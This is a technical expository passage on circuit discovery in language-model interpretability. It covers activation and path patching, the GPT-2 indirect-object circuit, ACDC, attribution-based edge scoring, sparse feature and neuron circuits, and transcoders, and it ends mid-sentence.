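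Resampled values come from a real run of the model on a second prompt, which the researcher has to choose. Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the components that represent the language. Neither patch would reveal a component that only registers that the answer should be a place, because that is true of all three prompts.

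Hadad and colleagues object that all these methods check only a finite list of inputs and substitutes. In image classifiers, they found that even infinitesimal perturbations could break the agreement between the network and a circuit found by sampling. They used software for proving properties of neural networks to find circuits that stay close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs or substitute values. They have done this for image classifiers but not for language models.

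### Path patching on the indirect-object task

Ablating a head changes the input of everything that reads from it, so ablation can't show which edge mattered. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test edges one at a time, and used it to explain how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task. One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary".

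The measure of success was the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The counterfactual version of each sentence used the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

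Testing the edge from a head to a receiver, such as a later head's query, takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run the three-name sentence and do the same.
3. Run the original sentence again. Give the sending head its output from the three-name sentence, hold every other head at its saved original output, and let the MLP layers recompute. Record what the receiver would now get as its input.
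4. Run the original sentence once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond. Measure how far the logit difference moves.

Because the other heads' outputs can't change in the third run, the change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. An edge in this graph therefore represents an effect that doesn't pass through another head, though it may pass through several MLPs.

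Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. Of the 144 heads, only a few in the last layers had a large direct effect, and patching three of them greatly reduced the logit difference. These three heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers passed the residual stream at each name through a head's OV matrix and then the model's output matrix. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the name mover heads.

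The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Taking their queries as the receiver, the researchers found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". When they patched these heads, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". The four heads, which they called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry information about both which name to avoid and where it first appeared. By swapping and randomising names, the researchers separated the two signals, and found that the logit difference was roughly

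2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the wrong one. Position matters more than the name itself. Tracing the S-inhibition heads' values back one more step led to heads that detect the repetition.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the next token |
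| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

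The circuit has 26 heads, which is 18% of the heads in the model. Wang and colleagues describe it as 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at each token position. When they fixed everything else they tested at its average, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more mistakes. The researchers added a sentence about Mary between the two clauses, and GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

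The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which the researchers never ablated in the main experiments. In a separate check, the model could still do the task after losing any single MLP except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together. So the 26 heads depend on a good deal of computation that the circuit doesn't describe.

Researchers still use this task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test of whether an AI agent can discover circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main classes of heads but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

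### Testing many paths at once

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood Research, extended path patching from single edges to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path through the network. To test the hypothesis that the second layer does not use the first layer's output, a researcher can replace only the x inside f₁(f₀(x)) with a counterfactual input. If the network's output stays the same, the hypothesis holds for those inputs.

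They applied this to the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues had explained, in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the minimal account, an induction head's keys depend on a previous-token head, while its queries and values come straight from the tokens. On their scale, a hypothesis that the induction heads don't matter scores 0%, and one that exactly matches the model's loss on every example scores 100%. The minimal account scored 28.2%.

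This was partly because some first-layer heads attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the token there. The induction heads could read both this copy and the original. Adding these paths raised the score to 48.6%. The part about keys hardly improved, which suggested that the heads also use information from further back than the previous token. The weights had correctly shown a strong connection between two heads, but not how much of the behaviour it accounted for.

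### Automating the search

Path patching by hand takes a lot of time and judgement. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. The user chooses a graph, a set of prompts with counterfactual versions, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph as the current circuit H.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
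3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace the value that the edge carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt.
4. If D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) is less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.

Here G is the full model and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's and is zero when they are identical.

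Each test compares the circuit with and without one edge, after all the earlier removals, so small losses can add up. With τ at 0.01, the algorithm could remove 100 edges that each add 0.009 to D, and D would reach 0.9 without any step crossing the threshold. The manual indirect-object circuit has a D of 0.44. The order of the tests can also affect the result, as it did in one of the tasks.

Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC's results against circuits that people had found by hand. One of these circuits completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small. All of them were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types. On the indirect-object task, with τ at 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. That run took eight minutes on one graphics processor.

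The other 17 heads were missing. At a much lower threshold of 0.00398, the circuit grew to 443 edges and included the negative name movers, but also several heads that aren't in the manual circuit. Lowering the threshold also enlarged the circuit in a small model that fills in argument names in Python documentation. A τ of 0.095 gave 34 edges with a D of 1.2, and a τ of 0.005 gave 258 edges with a D of 0.33. These experiments don't reveal a natural threshold, so the user largely chooses the size of an ACDC circuit.

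To compare methods without picking a single threshold, the researchers varied the threshold and scored how well ACDC separated the manual circuit's edges from all the others. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Task | KL divergence, counterfactual values | Task's own metric, counterfactual values | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
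| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The task's own metric did badly on the first two tasks, perhaps partly because a subgraph can score higher than the full model. On the indirect-object task, some subgraphs reached a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model, partly because they left out components that work against the right answer.

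Counterfactual values weren't always the best choice either. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC recovered both perfectly with zeros, but scored 0.68 and 0.20 with counterfactual values. For the trained language models, the reference circuits are doubtful. Wang and colleagues had described connections between classes of heads, and Conmy and colleagues turned these into 1,041 edges by joining every head in one class to every head in the next, so some of those edges probably do nothing.

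ACDC needs a separate test for every edge, and its larger runs took several hours even on GPT-2 small. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), heavy computation of this kind led researchers to use gradients to estimate the effect of patching instead.

### Learned masks

Another alternative is to train the selection. Each edge gets a number m between 0 and 1, and carries

m × (original value) + (1 − m) × (counterfactual value)

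Gradient descent adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss penalises masks for departing from the model's output and for keeping many edges. At the end, each m is rounded to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, which puts masks on nodes. A later method, Edge Pruning, puts a mask on every edge.

Training a mask considers all the edges together, which helps because their effects interact. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two edges enter the same component, the effect of changing one can depend on the other. A list of independent scores can't fully capture this. The researchers trained a second neural network on transformers with known circuits to predict the masks for transformers it hadn't seen. On the same 0-to-1 scale, its median score was 0.946, while a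 mask trained separately for each transformer scored 0.950. The transformers were small and partly artificial because nobody knows a real model's circuits with certainty.

The flexibility of learned masks is also a risk, because it may make them somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a model's weights so that it no longer had a working algorithm, then looked for circuits that still reproduced the original model's behaviour. Learned masks had some success at this, especially with zeros as the substitute values.

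### What an edge now means

The new definition let researchers study a complete behaviour, from prompt to prediction, and test each part of the explanation by changing the corresponding part of the model. It also scaled to bigger models. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) summarises a study of how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. In that study, 45 of the model's 5,120 heads accounted for 80% of the scores of the answer letters. The methods of 2021 could not have identified these heads from the weights.

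But these edges carry much less information than edges made of weights. A grid of weights between two curve detectors shows which orientations excite the later one and where. An edge that survives ACDC shows only that replacing its value changes the output by more than τ. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this localization and say explicitly that it identifies the parts that matter without considering what they compute. Wang and colleagues could explain the heads they found only because they also studied attention patterns, OV matrices and specially altered sentences.

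The nodes don't need to mean anything, either. One head in the Python documentation model does two different jobs at two token positions. Researchers who studied it by hand could tell the jobs apart because their graph had a node for each position. Conmy and colleagues used one node per head for all positions, so ACDC's output couldn't show the difference. Familiar labels can also mislead. The induction heads in the indirect-object circuit signal where a repeated name first appeared, which isn't the job they are named for.

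In a chain of edges, A can affect B and B can affect the output without A affecting the output. Mueller illustrates this with an example borrowed from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

A method that keeps only nodes with an effect on the output can therefore omit the steps that build an important intermediate result. Mueller examined a circuit for continuing numbered lists, whose nodes were learned features instead of heads. It included a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but no edges led into that feature. When Mueller searched for causes of the feature itself, the search found a chain from detectors of single numbers to detectors of lists and then of increasing sequences. It also found a feature for citations in square brackets,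 which was probably a quirk of the dataset. Keeping every local cause would make the graph too big to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping only some and using more varied data.

### Causes that ablation misses

Mueller also objects that intervening on one component at a time misses redundant causes. If two people throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it, then the bottle would still have broken without the first rock or without the second. Neither rock therefore counts as a cause if each is tested only by asking what would have happened without it.

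Conmy and colleagues had built a small case of this into a transformer. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, which makes it an OR gate. When both are 1, setting x to 0 changes nothing. ACDC therefore removes the edge from x, after which the edge from y becomes essential and stays. It finds one of the two causes, and the order of the search determines which. A method that ranked components by their gradients found neither.

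Real models have a related form of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They found these backup name movers by repeating path patching after the knockout. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually compensate only partly. In another study, backups made up about 70% of the loss, so the original component still had a visible effect. In the indirect-object case, however, the compensation was almost complete. Wang and colleagues could still find the name movers because path patching holds the other heads fixed, which stops the backups from reacting.

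It is debatable whether backup heads belong in the circuit, since they don't normally move the name. Someone studying what the model does on ordinary prompts could leave them out, but someone trying to disable the behaviour has to include them.

A more general remedy is to patch in both directions. The usual procedure, called noising, puts counterfactual values into a normal run to find what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts normal values into a counterfactual run to find what restores it. With the OR gate, the counterfactual run has x and y at 0, and restoring either one returns the output to 1, so denoising finds both. Denoising fails on an AND gate, because restoring only one input doesn't restore the output. Noising finds both inputs to an AND gate, because removing either one changes the output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing between the two with this difference in mind,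 and Mueller agrees that using both would help.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) label an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, as part of an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and as additive if both do. In the indirect-object circuit, the edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role, as one would expect if those heads back each other up, while the edges into an AND gate typically came from heads with different roles. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which is about locating mechanisms in models that undergo further training, also distinguishes noising circuits from denoising ones.

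The labels are reliable only if the two searches keep similar numbers of edges. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some additive edges will look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore made the two circuits about the same size, which worked acceptably in their tests. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing an ordinary circuit of equal size, so it included causes that noising had missed. But the combined circuit reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the ordinary one when run alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit so far is mainly theoretical.

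How much this matters depends on how common full redundancy is. Mueller argues that missing even a few causes is a problem, because some kinds of mechanism may be more redundant than others, and those kinds would then be missed every time. Even if a redundant cause should still have a small effect, because effects in neural networks vary by degree, he points out that researchers usually apply a threshold that treats small effects as zero. But he concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown two fully redundant causes acting at the same time in a large language model, and that causes in these networks more often have additive effects. Chen and colleagues' later results on GPT-2 small are consistent with this, since additive edges contributed far more to the output than either kind of gate.

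## Edges estimated by attribution

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take more than 32 million runs of the model. Finer nodes would require many more runs, since the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when a value inside the network changes slightly. Training depends on gradients, so standard software can compute them for every value in a network in a single backward pass, which starts at the output and works back through the layers. Multiplying an activation's gradient by the change a patch would make to that activation estimates the patch's effect on the output. If a neuron has a gradient of 3 and a patch would lower its activation by 0.5, the estimate is −1.5. Neel Nanda proposed this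 shortcut and called it attribution patching.

### A score for every edge

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the shortcut to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the score of an edge from node u to node v as

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L

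Here z_u is u's output on the original prompt, z′_u is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss L with respect to v's input on the original prompt. The loss is usually the task metric with the sign reversed. The formula uses the gradient at v's input because that input is a sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so a change in what u sends to v changes v's input by the same amount. If u's output changes by (−1, 0.5) and the gradient at v's input is (0.8, 2), the score is −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, so the patch should raise the loss by about 0.2.

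One run on the counterfactual prompt gives every z′_u. One run on the original prompt, followed by a backward pass, gives every z_u and every gradient. Scoring an edge then takes only a product of two stored vectors. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute score, and keep as many of the top edges as they want in the circuit.

EAP can't be used with every metric. Conmy and colleagues had recommended KL divergence for their search, but the divergence between the unpatched model and itself is zero. Because zero is its minimum, its gradient there is also zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference instead.

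### One unit under each definition

A single neuron is enough to show how the kinds of edge differ. Let

y = ReLU(2s + 3r − 4)

where s and r are signals that are either present (1) or absent (0), and treat y as the output of interest.

The weight edge from s is 2 on every input. When both signals are present, the total inside the ReLU is 1, so y is 1. Setting s to 0 lowers the total to −1 and y to 0, so the intervention reduces y by 1. But the slope of y with respect to s is 2 at that point, so the gradient estimates a reduction of 2. This estimate is too large because it assumes the slope stays at 2 when the total falls below zero, where the slope is actually 0.

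When only r is present, the total is −1, so the ReLU is off and y is 0. Adding s raises y to 1, but the gradient estimate of this change is 0 because the gradient is taken where the ReLU is off and the slope is 0.

An integrated gradient avoids both errors by averaging the slope along the whole change. As s goes from 0 to 1 with r held at 1, the slope is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second, so the average is 1.

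| Edge from s to y | Both present, remove s | Only r present, add s |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 2 |
| Intervention | −1 | +1 |
| Gradient estimate | −2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradient | −1 | +1 |

Even exact effects can't simply be added up. When both signals are present, removing either s or r alone lowers y by 1, but removing both also lowers it by only 1, since y can't fall below zero. Adding the two scores would give a drop of 2. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, point out that patching several components together adds a term for each pair of them, and that the computation needed to measure all these terms grows with the square of the number of components.

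### Integrated gradients for edges

Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for judging which parts of an input matter. Their method, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

where z and z′ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the two prompts. The model runs on m blends of the prompts, and the method averages the gradients. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough. KL divergence also works as a loss here, because the model's predictions on a blend differ from those on the original prompt.

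Blending the prompts changes all the signals at once, rather than one edge at a time. If s and r rise together from 0 to 1 in the example, the total only becomes positive in the last fifth of the path. The signal s then gets a score of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and r gets 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. These scores add up to the joint effect of 1, but neither equals the effect of removing one signal alone. Varying one node's activation while holding the other inputs fixed gives 1 for each signal, but it takes longer in a deep network because nodes in different layers need separate runs.

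On GPT-2 small, the advantage of EAP-IG over EAP depended on the task. Hanna and colleagues measured each circuit's faithfulness by setting all edges outside it to their counterfactual values. When the model had to name the country for a given capital, EAP-IG circuits beat EAP circuits by at least 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance. When it had to complete a span of years, the gap was around 0.1 for small circuits. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by exact patching soon passed 0.8.

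EAP did worst on subject–verb agreement, where the model is given a phrase like "The keys on the cabinet" and has to choose "are" over "is". Its circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges. EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, though the task requires it. It also selected many heads with no incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues prune such heads, since all their inputs would come from the counterfactual prompt, and this pruning left no circuit at 100 or 200 edges.

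EAP-IG's estimates weren't consistently closer to the exact effects, so closeness alone doesn't explain any advantage it has. They did correlate better with the exact effects, at above 0.8 on every task, and better matched them on which few dozen edges matter most.

The exact effects of single edges may not be the ideal target for attribution. On a task that asks for the category of a word, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully matched the model's performance. Circuits built from exact patching scores did not fully match it. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have succeeded by leaving out attention heads that work against the right answer.

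### How large the errors are

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact patching in the small model that completes Python documentation. The exact effects explained only 27% of the variance in the scores, and EAP overestimated the effects about twofold. For the edges with the largest errors, the effect levelled off as the edge's value approached its counterfactual value, much as the effect of s stops growing once the ReLU reaches zero.

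Despite these errors, EAP recovered the manually found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, presumably because EAP only has to rank important edges above unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues got even better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

Zhang and Wang checked the estimates in larger models. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one of the duplicate-token heads in the indirect-object circuit by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so someone who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it.

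To find the source of the errors, Zhang and Wang write the true effect of changing an activation by δ as

effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. H holds the second derivatives of the output, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Most of this curvature comes from the layers after the patched neuron rather than from the neuron's own activation function. When Zhang and Wang corrected for only the neuron's own curvature, the error rose above 750%.

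Computing the second term for the whole network takes one extra backward pass. On the indirect-object task in Llama 3.1 8B, including it cut the error from 20% to 8%, and splitting the change into five steps cut it to 3.5%. On factual recall, the error fell much less, from 53% to 49% even with five steps. The change can also be too large for a single correction. In Pythia-410M, the one-step version raised the error from 22% to 47%. A single step would not help with the ReLU example either, because the slope is constant on each side of the kink and the second derivative there is zero.

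Integrated gradients were about as accurate as the five-step correction in most of the smaller models. But computing them separately for every head in an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

### Features return as nodes

Cheap scores make it practical to use much smaller nodes than heads and layers. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used them to build circuits out of features, as the 2020 definition had intended. They found the features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), models that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

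x = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + ε

Here x is the activation vector, v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is that feature's activation, b is a constant vector and ε is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalises the size of ε and the sum of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The error ε accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept it in the graph as a node, so the graph still describes exactly what the model computes, but the error nodes have no known interpretation.

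A node's score is its indirect effect, the change in the metric when the node takes its value from the counterfactual prompt. Marks and colleagues estimated this with integrated gradients in ten steps, because plain attribution patching underestimated the effects of some early nodes. Edges get a similar score. Between a feature u in the residual stream and a feature d in the MLP that reads from it, for example, the score is

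(gradient of metric with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (change in u)

The same formula covers edges from an attention or MLP layer back into the stream. It needs a correction when both features are in the residual stream, one layer apart. Part of u's influence on d then passes through the attention and MLP nodes between them, which have edges of their own. To avoid counting this part twice, Marks and colleagues subtract it:

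(gradient of metric with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u − Σ_m gradient of d with respect to m × gradient of m with respect to u) × (change in u)

The sum runs over the intermediate nodes m. Suppose d rises by 1.5 in total for each unit of u, and the only intermediate node is an MLP feature. The feature rises by 0.4 for each unit of u and raises d by 2 for each unit of its own activation, so its contribution is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The direct edge accounts for the remaining 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. If the patch lowers u by 1 and the metric has a gradient of 3 with respect to d, the direct edge's score is 3 × 0.7 × (−1) = −2.1.

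The nodes are features again, but the edges differ from those used in 2020. Even a strong connection between two features scores zero if the first feature has the same activation on both prompts, or if the second has no influence on the chosen metric.

### Agreement and a biased classifier

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. The hardest include sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed around 1,500 to account for half. Destroying the performance required ablating only a few feature nodes, compared with hundreds of neurons.

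This comparison is biased toward the features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore also removed error nodes. Removing those for attention and MLP layers did moderate harm, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

For the "athlete" sentences, Marks and colleagues hand-labelled the nodes of an 86-node circuit, which was small enough to read. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that separates it from the verb, and later ones promote the matching verb form. This algorithm is plausible, but the circuit was far from complete, with a faithfulness of only 0.21.

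The second experiment tested whether the features' meanings were good enough to act on. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and it mostly did. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

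The classifier's circuit had 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. They made these choices without labels from the balanced set.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group's profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
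| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier came close to one trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues couldn't make the same edit with neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable. Even when they used the balanced labels to pick which neurons to remove, the result was much worse.

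I think this is strong evidence that the features are useful, but we learn little about the edges from it, because the researchers removed only nodes, as in the agreement tests. The edges matter more in another of their circuits, which predicts the word "to". One set of features recognises words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". Another recognises an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". The graph shows two largely separate routes to the same prediction, which a list of the features wouldn't reveal.

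### Neurons reconsidered

These results suggested that small circuits require learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of a layer's output or of the residual stream as a neuron, although such coordinates have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the MLP neurons, before the layer's second matrix mixes them.

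They repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar performance. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. With a different attribution rule, RelP, the neuron circuits were as small as the SAE circuits. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control agreement, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results. Running those 200 alone preserved the behaviour, and ablating them removed it. The pattern was similar in two Gemma 2 models.

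RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It leaves the model's normal run unchanged but treats three operations as linear when computing gradients:

- The normalisation step divides by a constant, fixed at its value on the current prompt.
- Attention patterns stay fixed, as in the calculations of Elhage and colleagues.
- The activation function SiLU, which multiplies x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1, becomes multiplication by a fixed σ(x).

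RelP scores a node by multiplying its change in activation by a modified gradient. For the SiLU, xσ(x), this gradient is computed with σ(x) held fixed. At x = 2, the output is about 1.76. The true slope is 1.09, which gives 2.18 when multiplied by x, while the slope with σ(2) fixed is 0.88, which gives 1.76, the same as the output. Near x = −1.28, the true slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would attribute none of the output of −0.28 to x, while RelP attributes all of it.

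Llama's MLP layers also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the layer's input. If the numbers are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each number by its ordinary gradient gives a score of 12 for each, which counts the product twice. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication, so the scores entering a layer add up to the scores leaving it.

RelP isn't exact. Its rule for SiLU, applied to a ReLU, gives a fixed multiplier of 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. This equals the ordinary gradient, so RelP would make the same two errors on the worked example. In real models, *RelP* (2025) reports that the method's scores on 100 indirect-object prompts were closer to exact patching than those of attribution patching, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

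### Edges between neurons

Arora and colleagues also tested the edges, which many studies of fine-grained circuits leave out. They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and scored an edge from neuron s to neuron t as

(share of t's activation that comes from s) × (t's own score for the output)

If t has an activation of 5, of which s contributes 2, and t's score is 10, the edge from s to t scores 4 (2/5 of 10). They computed one version of the edge scores that included routes through other MLP layers and another that blocked those routes to isolate the direct effect. They then removed low-scoring edges and ran the model with only the remaining ones.

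Direct edges did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues describe this as 10% of the candidates, but they also give a maximum of 500,000 possible edges per example, which would make it 20%. The 100,000 edges average about 100 per neuron, so even if the neurons are few, there are too many connections for anyone to read.

They also traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The neurons clearly affected the answer in the expected way, but the 23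 were chosen because they made sense, so they don't show how interpretable the other 234 are.

### Whether nodes must be learned

Arora and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that a small circuit requires learned features. Neurons are also part of the original model, so a circuit made of them needs no error nodes or extra training. A new method for learning features should therefore have to outperform MLP neurons, a comparison that Arora and colleagues recommend.

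But a small circuit can still be hard to understand. Marks and colleagues recruited raters from a group of machine learning researchers, who rated the features in the agreement circuit 62 out of 100 for interpretability and the neurons 30. Those were the less favourable kind of neuron, so the gap may be smaller for MLP activations. Still, some of the top neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit look like mixtures. One has high activations at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and strongly negative activations on plural words in German and Ukrainian. Both patterns have some connection to grammatical number, but it would be hard to guess what the neuron does in a new sentence.

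A possible solution is to interpret groups of neurons instead of single ones. A follow-up paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automatically groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and push the same outputs up or down. A language model then describes each group, and another model tests the description by using it to predict the group's scores. On the state-capitals task, the model's descriptions predicted which input tokens mattered about as well as human labels did (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78). They predicted effects on the output better than human labels did (0.81 against 0.65), though the system had generated several descriptions for each group and kept the one that scored best.

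## Linear and nonlinear edges

Gradient estimates become inaccurate when the slope changes partway through a patch. One way to avoid this is to rebuild the network for each prompt with fixed slopes between nodes. Each edge then carries a constant multiple of the source's activation, which can be computed exactly. However, the rebuilt network may not work in the same way as the original.

### What makes an edge linear

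An edge is linear if the source adds a fixed multiple of its activation to the target's input. If two sources have activations of 2 and 3 and edge weights of 0.5 and −1, they contribute 1 and −3, so the target's input is −2. Each contribution is the same whether or not the other source is active, so we can say how much of the input came from each source. There is no single way to do this when effects overlap, as they did for the two signals in the ReLU example.

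An edge is nonlinear if the signal passes through an operation whose effect depends on what else is active. In a transformer, these operations are the activation functions inside the MLP layers, the normalisation step and the softmax, which converts attention scores into proportions.

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so the signal from one feature depends on the others. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream and another adds 4 to the second. The stream has length 5, so dividing by the length leaves the first feature with a signal of 0.6. Without the second feature, the length would be 3 and the first feature's signal would be 1. The softmax creates a similar dependence between positions. If a head has only two positions to attend to and their scores are equal, each gets half of its attention. If a third position with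 the same score is added, each gets a third, although the first two scores haven't changed.

Many edges between SAE features are nonlinear. In the circuits of Marks and colleagues, an edge from a residual-stream feature to an MLP feature runs through all the neurons in that MLP layer, so they had to score it with a gradient, which can change when anything else in the network changes.

### Bridging the MLP

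In 2024, two groups got around the MLP by replacing it with a transcoder. They were Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An SAE reconstructs the same activations that it takes in, but a transcoder takes an MLP layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y:

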